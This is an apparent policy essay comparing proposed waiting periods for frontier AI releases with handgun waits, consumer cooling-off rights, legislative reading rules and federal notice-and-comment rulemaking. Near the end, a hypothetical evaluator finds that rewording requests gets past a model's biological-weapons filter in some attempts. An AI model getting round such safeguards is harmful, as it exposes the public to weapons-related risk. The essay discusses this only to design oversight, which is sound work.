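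Amodei is therefore seeking a law that binds every frontier company, and he hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. The arithmetic partly supports his caution, though less now than later. With four new models a year, each making research 1.2 times as fast, Anthropic would lose about 40 days of research a year to a 60-day wait. If each model doubled the speed, it would lose about 120 days, which could use up a lead of a few months over rivals that did not wait.

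### Who would check

The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part of the rule to police. An engineer might use the new model on day three to fix a safety-testing tool that the team training the next model also uses. Because the rule bars research "aimed at" improving capabilities, the engineer would arguably have complied, even though the fix speeds up the next model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that many edge cases exist. Their test would close the loophole but probably also delay some useful safety research.

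An outside checker would also need to know what the company's computers are doing. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a delay on internal use without audited compute records, because a company could do the barred research on machines that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job with its user, the model involved and the code or data. An outside auditor would verify a public summary, perhaps every two weeks. That summary could easily appear after a 14-day wait had ended, so it would be better for catching violations than for stopping them.

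The 14-day rule as quoted does not name anyone to check compliance. Amodei's proposed law would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could verify whether a company's safety practices work as it describes. Anthropic has already agreed to independent assessment by METR, which could also check the 14-day wait. The public would have limited access to the evidence if Anthropic handled it as it did in METR's November assessment, where it redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. But METR could still publish its main conclusions, and stating whether Anthropic had kept to the 14 days would reveal very little that a competitor could use.

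## Cooling-off periods for guns and consumer purchases

Governments used fixed waiting periods long before anyone proposed them for AI, usually to give people time to change their minds. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) mentions waits for gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. Of these, handgun waits have the best-measured effects. In American states with such a law, a handgun buyer must wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying the gun and receiving it. The rule is content-neutral, meaning that a collector waits as long as someone planning a murder.

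### Handgun waiting periods

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) suggests three ways a wait could save lives. Anger or a suicidal impulse may pass before the buyer gets the gun. The buyer may lose the opportunity to use it, for example because the intended victim has left town. And someone with a violent but short-lived reason for wanting a gun may not bother to buy one.

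"Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" examines every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. The waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. The standard error implies a range of about 5% to 28% for the percentage reduction. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch to other weapons.

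States choose when to adopt a wait, and they may change their policing at the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. The Act created new waits in 19 states that had not chosen them. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides, along with a 6% fall in gun suicides.

The Brady result is less secure than this agreement suggests. The Act introduced background checks along with the waits, and the effect on gun homicides is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for those checks. That effect may also depend on how researchers classify the states, since Luca and colleagues classified 16 of them differently from an earlier study. The suicide result over the full 45 years does not hold up when the analysis allows each state its own long-run trend.

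Public Health Law Research describes a 2005 review of seven studies that could not determine whether waiting periods worked. The research organisation RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the fifth edition of its review of 18 kinds of gun policy. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds moderate evidence, its second-highest rating, that waits reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce firearm homicides or total suicides. These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, which is probably why total homicides can have a better rating than firearm homicides.

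Recent studies mostly find that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides, but they differ on how much. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) estimates that they reduce firearm suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses death records from 1959 to 2019 and estimates a 12% reduction in firearm suicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) estimates that Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait increased handgun suicides by about 30%. However, this estimate comes from one state where the rate was already rising, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

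There is reason to doubt the 12% figure. Hadah and colleagues found that when states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. A waiting period for guns should have little effect on suicides by other methods, so something else had probably changed in those states. Hadah and colleagues also acknowledge that states often pass several gun laws together, so their estimate may include the effects of other laws. No single figure is settled, but 5% looks like a safer estimate than 12%.

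Even a waiting period of a few days can matter because suicidal crises often pass quickly and guns are unusually lethal. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* puts the fatality rate at about 90% for attempts with a firearm and 53% for hanging. If 100 people who would have shot themselves all attempted hanging instead, about 37 more of them would survive.

The right length for a waiting period is less clear. Hadah and colleagues find that each extra day is associated with fewer firearm suicides. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that state waiting periods ranged from 3 to 14 days in January 2024. These laws therefore provide little evidence about a wait of 30 or 90 days.

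A wait also does little if the buyer can easily get a gun some other way. Arnold and Priestley found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without a wait. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that most gun owners have more than one gun, and that a wait can't affect someone buying an additional one. The objection is good for many purchases, though not for a first gun. Both limits have close equivalents in AI. Someone who can't yet use one developer's new model may find a similar one elsewhere, and a wait does nothing about dangerous models already on the market.

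### Waits and background checks

The gun studies also allow a rough comparison between a fixed wait and triggered review. A background check is a kind of triggered review because it stops only buyers whose records mark them as dangerous. A would-be murderer with a clean record passes the check but still has to wait. In the analysis by Luca and colleagues, waits reduced gun homicides, while background checks had no statistically significant effect on them in either period.

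That seems to favour the fixed wait, but Napoletano reports that RAND's review finds moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides, and limited evidence for waits. So the gun research supports the idea that a wait can help with dangerous people whom a check misses, but it does not show that waits work better than checks.

In November 1998 an instant background check replaced the Brady wait, and many states dropped their own waits because they no longer needed the time to investigate buyers. But a faster check does not give an angry buyer time to calm down. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI by dropping a 30-day wait once testers can finish in three days, even if monitored use during the other 27 days would have revealed faults that the tests missed.

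### The right to cancel a purchase

Consumer law often lets people buy immediately and change their minds afterwards. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule from the early 1970s, Americans have three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Supporters of the rule worried about high-pressure selling to people who could not walk out because the salesman was in their home.

Few buyers use the right to cancel. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that have to offer it. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), he reports that 53% of sellers who gave only written notice said their buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of sellers who also told buyers about the right. More than four-fifths of those who answered a question about cost said the right had cost them very little or nothing. These figures rely on the sellers' memories, which may be inaccurate.

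The right to cancel may help buyers even if few use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. But in his earlier article, he thought cancellations were probably too rare to deter bad selling practices.

One likely reason cancellations are rare is that the purchase stands unless the buyer cancels it. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes research from Deakin University in Australia, which found that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. A handgun wait has the opposite default, because the buyer must return to the shop to get the gun.

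The equivalent of a right to cancel for an AI model would be to release it immediately and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer would then have to take a product away from paying customers, which becomes harder as more of them rely on it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, but only once the Commerce Department had imposed export controls. Withdrawal also can't undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model.

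A wait before release prevents that attack on the second day, but it can have the same default problem, because a model scheduled to launch on day 30 goes out if nobody does anything. A rule meant to make leaders reconsider could instead cancel the launch unless the board votes for it again at the end of the wait. The Deakin result suggests that being asked again makes a difference, although a board is very different from a shopper.

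### Waits that seldom change the decision

If most people subject to a waiting period have already made up their minds, it burdens all of them but changes few decisions. For example, a collector who has to wait a week for a handgun still buys it.

The actual delay can also be longer than the legal minimum. A developer that has to reschedule engineers, partners and computing capacity around a 30-day wait might not release its model until day 45.

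A waiting rule can also survive without good evidence that it works. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that consumer cooling-off periods have lasted because the experts who advised governments gradually adopted new justifications for them, not because the periods solved the problems they were meant to solve. Lawmakers could guard against this in AI by requiring developers to record whether they changed or cancelled a launch during the wait, and why.

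### Asymmetric paternalism

The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues set out a general argument for such rules in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They defend "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake but cost everyone else little. If we ignore the cost of running the rule, it is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others.

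Handgun waits can pass this test even if very few buyers are impulsive. Hadah and colleagues value a life at $13.7 million. At that value, a wait that caused each buyer $50 worth of inconvenience would break even if it prevented one death in about 274,000 purchases. This calculation leaves out people who need a gun for self-defence during the wait, and there is little good research on this subject.

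Delaying a frontier model costs much more than delaying a gun or consumer purchase. Suppose a 30-day wait costs a developer and its customers $100 million, and a reckless release does $10 billion of harm. The wait would then be worthwhile as a cooling-off period only if reflection stopped a reckless release at least once in about every 100 waits. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often reflection would stop a release.

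A more basic difference is that paternalism protects people from their own mistakes, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. A developer may release a risky model because it gets the profits while others bear most of the risk. That may not be a mistake from the developer's point of view, so more time to think would not change its mind.

### Can a company cool off?

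An angry gun buyer may calm down in two days, but dozens of people who have worked on a launch plan for months will probably see it much the same way 30 days later.

For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to an impulse is the pressure to respond when a rival releases a better model. Suppose a rival launches on Monday and the company's leaders decide to move their own launch forward to Friday, skipping a week of safety tests. If they had to wait 30 days after that decision, they would have time for the tests and gain little by skipping them. The wait would work more by removing the opportunity to rush, as it does for a gun buyer who can't get the weapon in time, than by letting the impulse fade. The commercial pressure might well continue, since the rival would be winning customers throughout the 30 days.

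Whether a waiting period can prevent an impulsive release depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when training ends, a developer can complete the wait, keep the model ready and release it the day a rival launches, much as someone who already has a gun at home can use it without waiting. To prevent that, the clock would have to start when the developer files a notice of its intended launch date. The notice would also have to expire, because otherwise developers would file one for every model as early as possible and, once the wait was over, launch whenever they liked.

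The closest real example is OpenAI's 13-day delay in releasing GPT-5.6, after which the company went ahead with the open launch it had planned.

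## Separate readings and minimum days in print for bills

Many legislatures must wait before passing a bill, either because each chamber has to read it on several separate days or because the final text has to be in print for a minimum time before the vote. The wait largely doesn't depend on the bill's content, so a bill to rename a bridge usually waits as long as one that rewrites the tax code. These rules are a closer match for AI releases than handgun waiting periods are, because a legislature, like an AI developer, is an organisation with deadlines and negotiated plans, and the people in a hurry can often waive the wait.

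### Separate days and final text

The Texas constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on "three several days", meaning three separate days. The House Research Organization's *How a bill becomes law* (2025) explains the steps in the Texas House. At the first reading, a clerk reads out the bill's caption and the speaker sends the bill to a committee. Members debate the bill at the second reading, when a simple majority can amend it. They vote again at the third reading, when an amendment needs a two-thirds vote.

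Colonial assemblies read whole bills aloud, but Texas apparently never did, according to Texas Legal Guide's *Article III, Section 32 of the Texas Constitution*. Clerks there read only a bill's number, author and part of the title. The useful part of the rule today is the time between readings.

Separate readings do not guarantee that anyone has time to study the final text, because members can amend a bill at the last reading and pass it minutes later. California had a worse version of this problem, known as "gut and amend". KPBS's *Election 2016 FAQ* (2016) describes how leaders would replace the contents of a well-advanced bill with those of another. In November 2016 the state's voters passed Proposition 54, which requires a bill to be online in its final form for at least 72 hours before the vote. Any amendment restarts the 72 hours. New York similarly requires a bill to be on legislators'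 desks for three days.

*The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure* points out that the US Constitution has no three-reading rule, although many state and foreign constitutions do. All these waits last days, whereas the wait Blackman proposes for Congress would last months.

### Why a legislature would bind itself

A legislature may need a rule even though a majority can take more time whenever it wants. One reason, Gersen and Posner argue, is that legislators' interests can differ from the public's. Legislators might want to pass a favour for a donor before voters notice. A similar problem exists inside the legislature, because the leaders who negotiated a bill know what it contains and the other members may not. If the leaders want to vote before anyone finds an awkward clause, ordinary members can't count on them to offer more time.

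Deliberation can also fail when legislators panic after a terrorist attack and grant powers they would reject a week later. A rule adopted in calmer times protects them from that, provided they can't easily suspend it.

A different theory treats a new law as an investment that lawmakers can't fully undo. In a model by Parisi and colleagues, which Fagan and Khan summarize, lawmakers have more reason to delay when the legal environment is becoming more certain and the short-term benefits of acting are small. In three days, people can learn what a bill says and who objects to it, but they seldom become much more certain about how a tax or a climate target will work.

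### What happens during the wait

While a bill is in print, opponents can organise, and its sponsor may find that it has less support than expected. CalMatters (2025) reports that Senator Lena Gonzalez introduced a bill to limit Los Angeles' "mansion tax" three days before the California session was due to end. Tenants' advocates and a taxpayers' association both opposed it, for different reasons. Gonzalez withdrew it a day later, saying "We wanted more time". She also blamed the crowded calendar, so the opposition may not have been decisive.

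A wait also gives absent members time to return, which makes it harder to win a vote by surprise. It gives staff, lobbyists and officials time to look for drafting errors, such as a reference to the wrong section of an existing law. They miss some, and Texas has a procedure for recalling a bill from the governor to correct mistakes that people notice only after both chambers have passed it.

But finding an error is of little use without time to fix it. In the same California session, leaders unveiled several budget bills the day before a committee considered them, when it was too late to amend them. Members of both parties complained. Under the 72-hour rule, a senator who spots a bad clause two days into the wait can ask for a correction, but the correction starts another 72-hour wait, which can kill the bill near the end of a session.

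An AI developer would face the same choice if testers found a fault on day 25 of a 30-day waiting period and any change to the model restarted the period. The developer could fix the fault and wait another 30 days, or leave it and release the model in five. A compromise could follow the Texas rule for third readings, which allows late changes but requires more votes for them. A rule for AI could let a developer make a narrow repair without restarting the period if an outside tester confirms that the repair does nothing else.

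### New York's messages of necessity

New York's governor can waive the three-day wait by sending the legislature a "message of necessity". The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), a transcript from 20 May, shows how little this involves. The Rules Committee met and approved an emergency spending bill while the Senate paused for five minutes. A senator then asked whether there was a message at the desk, the presiding officer said there was, and the chamber accepted it by voice vote without anyone asking why the waiver was necessary.

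There was a good reason to hurry in this case, because the state budget was seven weeks late and the bill, the fourteenth of its kind that year, kept the government running for another few days. But Senator Tom O'Mara used the debate to complain about the main budget bills, which he expected senators to vote on with "12, 15 hours notice".

NYPIRG's *Tale of the Tape* (2026), from a New York watchdog group, counts the bills that passed either chamber with a message of necessity. The average fell from about 112 a year in 1995 to 2000, including 144 in 1996, to about 11 a year in 2012 to 2022. The count rose to 29 in 2026, the most since 2011.

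These totals are a poor guide to how well the rule works. Of the 29 bills in 2026, 15 were emergency appropriations like the one on 20 May, nine were main budget bills, and five dealt with matters such as pay agreements for state employees. The two chambers jointly passed 759 bills by early June, so the governor waived the wait for only a small share of legislation, but that share included the state's $268.5 billion budget. The Empire Center, a think tank, found in 2023 that governors had used the waiver for at least eight of the previous ten budgets.

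The budget also included several contested policies. Newsday (2026) reports that it delayed parts of the state's climate law, changed auto insurance rules and limited the activities of federal immigration agents. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the climate changes only in mid-March, two weeks before the budget was due. On 26 May the Senate passed the measure containing the climate and insurance changes 52 to 11, and the Assembly passed it 109 to 34, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* (2026).

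Given those margins, three more days would probably not have defeated the measure, though they might have changed some details. But the case for skipping them was still weak. The budget passed 57 days late, so a full wait would have lengthened the delay by only about 5%, and the legislature could have covered the extra days with one more emergency bill.

The governor had little reason to allow the extra days, though. Newsday describes late budgets as a bargaining tactic for Hochul, who controls much of the process. If negotiations run past 1 April, legislators don't get paid until they approve a final budget. Waiting can therefore mean going without pay for the members who would benefit from reading the bills, but not for the governor, who can waive the waiting period.

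Legislators' views of the rule can also depend on whether their party is in power. In 2023 O'Mara, a Republican, asked the Democratic senator Liz Krueger why the Senate was voting on budget bills with little more than 24 hours' notice. WSKG (2023) reports that Krueger agreed with him but said it was not her decision. When her party was in the minority, she had introduced a bill to make budget bills wait ten days, but it did not pass.

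### Waivers in Texas and California

In Texas, by contrast, four-fifths of a chamber can suspend the three-day rule. The Senate does this routinely and the House rarely does, according to course material from Achieving the Dream, an education nonprofit. If all 31 senators vote, seven can block a suspension. A bill that a quarter of the Senate strongly opposes should therefore still get its separate days, and bills that skip the wait are more likely to be ones that few senators mind.

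The Texas House can also save time because it counts legislative days, which end whenever it adjourns. It can pass a bill at second reading on Tuesday morning, adjourn, reconvene and hold the third reading that afternoon. For this to work, the Tuesday morning session must continue Monday's legislative day, so the House has to recess on Monday rather than adjourn. The House mostly does this for local and uncontested bills, but a drafter who wants a real interval would do better to count hours, as California does.

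California's waiver is much harder to use. The governor must first declare a state of emergency, such as a fire, flood or earthquake, and tell the legislature in writing that the bill can't wait. Two-thirds of the chamber must then agree in a recorded vote. Micheli (2024) found in *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?* that the legislature had used the waiver only once, on 16 March 2020, to pass two emergency spending bills at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

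| State | Wait | Who can waive it | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Readings on three separate days | Four-fifths of the chamber | Routine in the Senate, rare in the House |
| California | 72 hours after the final text goes online | The governor, in a declared emergency, with two-thirds of the chamber | Two bills by June 2024 |
| New York | Three days on legislators' desks | The governor, with the chamber's acceptance | 29 bills in 2026 |

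In September 2025, California's legislature extended its session by a day instead of skipping the required wait before voting on a bill. The governor and legislative leaders had finished a deal on the state's greenhouse gas trading programme too late for a vote by the Friday deadline. RCRC's *Like the Energizer Bunny, the Legislature Keeps Going and Going and Going…* (2025), from an association of rural counties, reports that the text went online on the Wednesday, so the legislature could not vote before midday on Saturday.

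So lawmakers followed the rule for a major, heavily lobbied package. The rule did not make the negotiations more open, and CalMatters reports that the lawmakers who complained about last-minute deals still overwhelmingly approved them. When the wait starts after bargaining ends, everyone else can object to the deal, but the leaders have little reason to reopen it.

### Why courts seldom enforce the wait

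A legislature that breaks its own timing rule may face no legal consequences. Many American courts follow the enrolled-bill doctrine, under which a judge treats the final signed copy of a law as conclusive proof that the legislature passed it properly. The judge does not check the legislature's journals to see whether the readings took place on separate days. The US Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for federal laws in 1892. Its defenders argue that people need to be able to rely on published laws and that judges should respect the legislature as an equal branch of government.

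Courts have also declined to question the reasons for a waiver. The Texas constitution of 1876 allowed a chamber to suspend the three-day rule only in cases of "imperative public necessity", which the bill had to state. In 1887 a Texas court held that the legislature was the "sole judge" of whether the necessity existed. The ruling left the requirement with little force, and the state dropped it in 1999. Federal agencies have less freedom to skip a wait, because courts can review their claims of good cause.

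Proposition 54 gives challengers a stronger argument because, under its text, a bill may not "ultimately become a statute" without the 72 hours in print, and the time of publication online is easy to check. However, Capitol Weekly's *A deep dive into Prop 54* noted that the measure left unclear what happens to a bill that passes its first chamber in final form without the full notice.

### Making a waiver cost something

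Britain's Parliament relies more on ministers explaining their haste than on a fixed legal wait. Bills normally have gaps between their stages, but the government can ask for a faster timetable. In *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that ministers who ask for one explain to Parliament why it is necessary. It also favoured a presumption that fast-tracked laws include a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Parliament renews it, so the government has to defend the law again when there is more time.

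There is little good evidence on whether any of these waits produces better laws. The counts from New York and California measure how often governments skip the wait, not how often the resulting laws contain mistakes. Researchers could compare how often legislatures have to correct laws passed with and without a waiver. But emergency bills may deal with harder problems, and so might have needed more corrections even if the legislature had waited.

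The evidence on waivers is more useful for designing an AI rule. In New York, the governor can very easily waive the wait for a contested bill, and governors regularly do so for the budget. The Texas rule makes a waiver hard to get when a bill has many opponents, and the California rule makes it hard to get without a disaster. A wait that applies to every bill is therefore most likely to fail on the bills where it matters most if the person in a hurry can easily waive it.

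With AI, the pressure for a waiver would probably be greatest for the most capable models, because they are worth the most to the developer and to a government that wants to stay ahead of other countries. If one official could waive a 30-day wait by letter, those models might seldom wait. Lawmakers could require a second body to agree and the official to publish the reasons. They could also add the skipped days to the developer's next wait, so a company that released a model after 10 days instead of 30 would have to hold its next one for 50. A developer with a real emergency would still accept the longer wait, but one that only wanted to beat a rival's launch might not.

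## Notice, comment and delayed effect in US rulemaking

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, allow time for public comment, and wait again before the final rule takes effect. Unlike a legislature, the agency must also answer serious objections, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't.

### From proposal to effect

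Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to limit a chemical that paint factories emit. On 1 March it publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice describes the proposed rule and the law that authorises it. Anyone can comment until a date the agency chooses, say 30 April. The agency then revises the rule and publishes the final version on 1 December, with its reasons and its replies to the main objections.

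In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes two further delays before the rule takes effect. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, so the paint rule could start on 31 December. For a "major" rule, the Congressional Review Act requires 60 days from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. The two waits run at the same time, so if the paint rule is major, it could start on 30 January. Congress can pass a resolution rejecting the rule.

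The 30-day minimum wait does not depend on a rule's subject, so it is the same for a rule on the colour of road signs as for one on toxic air pollution. The 60-day wait applies to rules that a White House office judges to be major, often based on whether they will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. About 4% of the 27,000 rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 were major.

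If officials underestimate a rule's importance, the rule still waits 30 days, though it should have waited 60. A law on AI could work the same way, with a 14-day wait for every frontier model and a 60-day wait for those that tests mark as dangerous. If the tests missed a dangerous model, it would still wait 14 days.

### The duty to answer

Legislators can ignore objections raised while a bill is in print. An agency has to consider public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*.

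Suppose a paint maker sends EPA measurements showing that the filter the rule requires stops working in cold weather. EPA can change the rule, or it can explain why the measurements are wrong or don't matter. If it ignores them, the company can sue, and a judge may send the rule back.

Courts also expect the proposal to identify the studies the agency relies on, since nobody can rebut evidence they haven't seen. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have expected it, the agency may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. California's rule for bills is stricter, since any amendment restarts the 72 hours.

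These duties take a lot of work. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the law professor Richard Pierce complains that Congress asked for a "concise general" statement of reasons, but judges have turned this into a statement of hundreds of pages for a major rule. He also describes agencies spending thousands of hours on a proposal so it will survive a lawsuit. By the time the public sees the proposal, the agency may have settled most of the important questions.

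### Do comments change rules?

The evidence suggests that comments change some rules, mostly in their details, and that well-funded commenters have more influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

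The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* finds that, for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but a smaller share of the requests for changes of substance. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

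*DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs of comments and rule provisions. The agency had adopted wording from the comment in 13.8% of pairs, dealt with the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. The sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added, so the share of successful comments is probably lower across whole rules. But the AI model may have missed some influence. A check by hand of 19 pairs that it had put in other categories found borrowed wording in most of them.

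Commenters can have a low success rate even when agencies listen to them. If a paint maker wants a weaker limit and a health charity wants a stronger one, the agency has to disappoint at least one of them. The quality of comments also varies a lot. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research finding that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups send enormous ones that seem designed for a later lawsuit.

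### Does the procedure slow agencies down?

Many legal scholars believe these duties have "ossified" rulemaking, meaning that agencies take so long over each rule that they make too few or look for ways to avoid the process. The early evidence was mostly case studies of slow rules, which can't show whether slowness is typical.

Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee tested the idea on much larger samples. Their 2010 study covered 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports that most of these rules took well under two years from proposal to final version. Rules that the White House reviewed finished faster, except among the minority that were already very slow. The Yackees suggest that agencies give more attention to rules they know will face review.

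*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covers 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department's annual output of rules rose by more than half between the two periods. Most rules took less than a year from proposal to final version, and the average time changed little.

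A rising count is weak evidence that procedure did no harm, because agencies may also have had more to do. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave the Fish and Wildlife Service a large new job, and its output rose by over 170%, but it might have risen further with less procedure.

Pierce objects that the Yackees started counting too late, because agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules, which took about four years before the proposal and another year and a half after it. Applying the same ratio to Interior, he calculates that a rule that took two years by the Yackees' measure would have taken more than seven in total. This calculation is doubtful because the EPA rules dealt with toxic air pollution and were probably harder to write than most of Interior's.

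Pierce's other main objection, which is stronger, is that ossification affects only the roughly 100 rules a year with very large economic effects, so an average over thousands of routine rules would hide it. But he concedes that nobody has systematically measured a large sample of those rules either.

The rules Pierce has in mind are the better comparison for AI because every frontier model would be a high-stakes case with well-funded objectors. Even the durations the Yackees report would be too long for an industry that can move from a limited preview to general release within weeks. Most of the delay in rulemaking comes from preparing and defending the rule, not from the 30-day wait at the end. A law that copied the duty to answer comments without setting a deadline could therefore delay models much longer than a plain 30-day wait would.

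### The good-cause exception

An agency can skip the comment period if it finds "good cause" that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes its reasons. Agencies tend to use "impracticable" when a law sets a tight deadline, "unnecessary" for technical corrections, and "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies. They can also use good cause to shorten the 30-day and 60-day waits. Courts have said they will read the exception narrowly.

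Agencies nevertheless use the good cause exception often. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a sample of 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies published about 35% of major rules (±7 percentage points) and 44% of other rules (±4 points) without first proposing them. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of those major rules, or roughly 27% of all major rules. For the other 23%, they relied on other exceptions, such as laws that required the agency to act without comments.

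Agencies cited an emergency for only 19 of the 92 major rules that GAO examined closely and for which they had claimed good cause. They cited a legal deadline for 36 and a law that dictated the rule's content for 31. Congress set many of the deadlines, so agencies waived the normal procedure partly because legislators had demanded rules faster than it allowed. A law on AI could create the same problem if, for example, a defence contract required a developer to deliver a new model before its waiting period ended.

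Agencies often ask for comments on such a rule after it has taken effect, when they have less reason to answer. They asked for comments on 77 of the 123 major rules in GAO's detailed review, but never followed up on 26 of those 77. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance and attracted 4,627 comments. Agencies published follow-ups to the other 51 rules and changed the text of 31. For example, the Department of Homeland Security dropped two requirements from a 2009 rule on screening air cargo after people objected, which reduced the rule's cost. The change took almost two years, and the original rule applied in the meantime.

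The 31 changes suggest that taking comments first would have improved many of these rules, though agencies may have been more likely to follow up when they already knew something needed fixing.

In its 2026 report, GAO counted 128 major rules issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11% of the total. This count covers only two types of rule, while the earlier count covered all types, so comparing them doesn't show that agencies became more careful. More than half of the 128 date from 2020 and 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The 128 include 116 interim rules, which take effect immediately and are open to comment afterwards. Agencies never followed up on 64 of these.

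### Good cause in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without taking comments, where the good-cause exception allowed it. Few agencies have used the exception this way so far. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that the public should be able to dispute an agency's new reading of the law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which generally favours deregulation, has also published doubts about this use of the exception.

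Hart-Curran and Kranz cite the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That is no higher than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, although the definitions may differ. The reasons agencies give for skipping notice and comment, and the kinds of rules they apply those reasons to, have changed more clearly.

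In July 2025, for example, EPA claimed good cause to delay pollution requirements for iron and steel plants with immediate effect, before taking comments. Environmental groups sued that month. EPA took comments and published a final version in December. In July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the original delay because, even if EPA had lacked good cause, the court could no longer offer any meaningful relief. The plants therefore got about five months of delay without prior comment, and the court did not decide whether that was legal.

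ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, warns in *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024) that a 2020 Supreme Court decision could widen the loophole. Read broadly, the decision would let agencies put any rule into effect first and take comments later, without showing good cause.

Late review would be even less useful for an AI model because a court can cancel a rule for the future but can't recall published weights. Any outside check on a waiver should therefore come before release.

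### Notice and comment for a model release

An equivalent for AI would require the developer to first publish a risk report describing its tests, their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the release safe enough. The 30-day waiting period would start only when the report was published. Existing disclosure duties generally let a developer report as late as the day of release, when objections can no longer delay it.

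Someone also needs the right to object. If everyone has it, the developer may have to deal with thousands of form letters and objections from rivals who profit from delay. A law could let anyone comment but require answers only to objections with evidence that might change the decision to release. At least one independent evaluator would need access to the model to produce such evidence.

The third part is a duty to answer. Suppose the evaluator reports on day 12 that rewording a request gets past the model's biological-weapons filter in four of 50 attempts. The developer could repair the filter or explain, with evidence, why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer is much more likely to change a filter than the model, since retraining could take months.

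Unlike an agency, a developer would be judging objections to its own product, and it could write "we disagree" and release the model on day 30. A regulator or court would therefore need the power to hold the model back until the developer gave a proper answer. To keep this from becoming a full approval rule, the law could limit the reviewer to deciding whether the developer had dealt with the evidence, and allow perhaps ten days for that decision. American courts have found it hard to keep their review of agencies that narrow, as the length of agencies' explanations shows.

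Publishing the risk report creates the most serious security problem. A report detailed enough for outsiders to check might describe which software flaws the model can exploit, or which requests still get past its safeguards. Objections can be as dangerous, since the best way to prove that a filter fails is to show how to defeat it. Giving evaluators access also increases the risk of theft or leaks. Requiring the developer to answer objections adds little risk if it can send sensitive replies privately.

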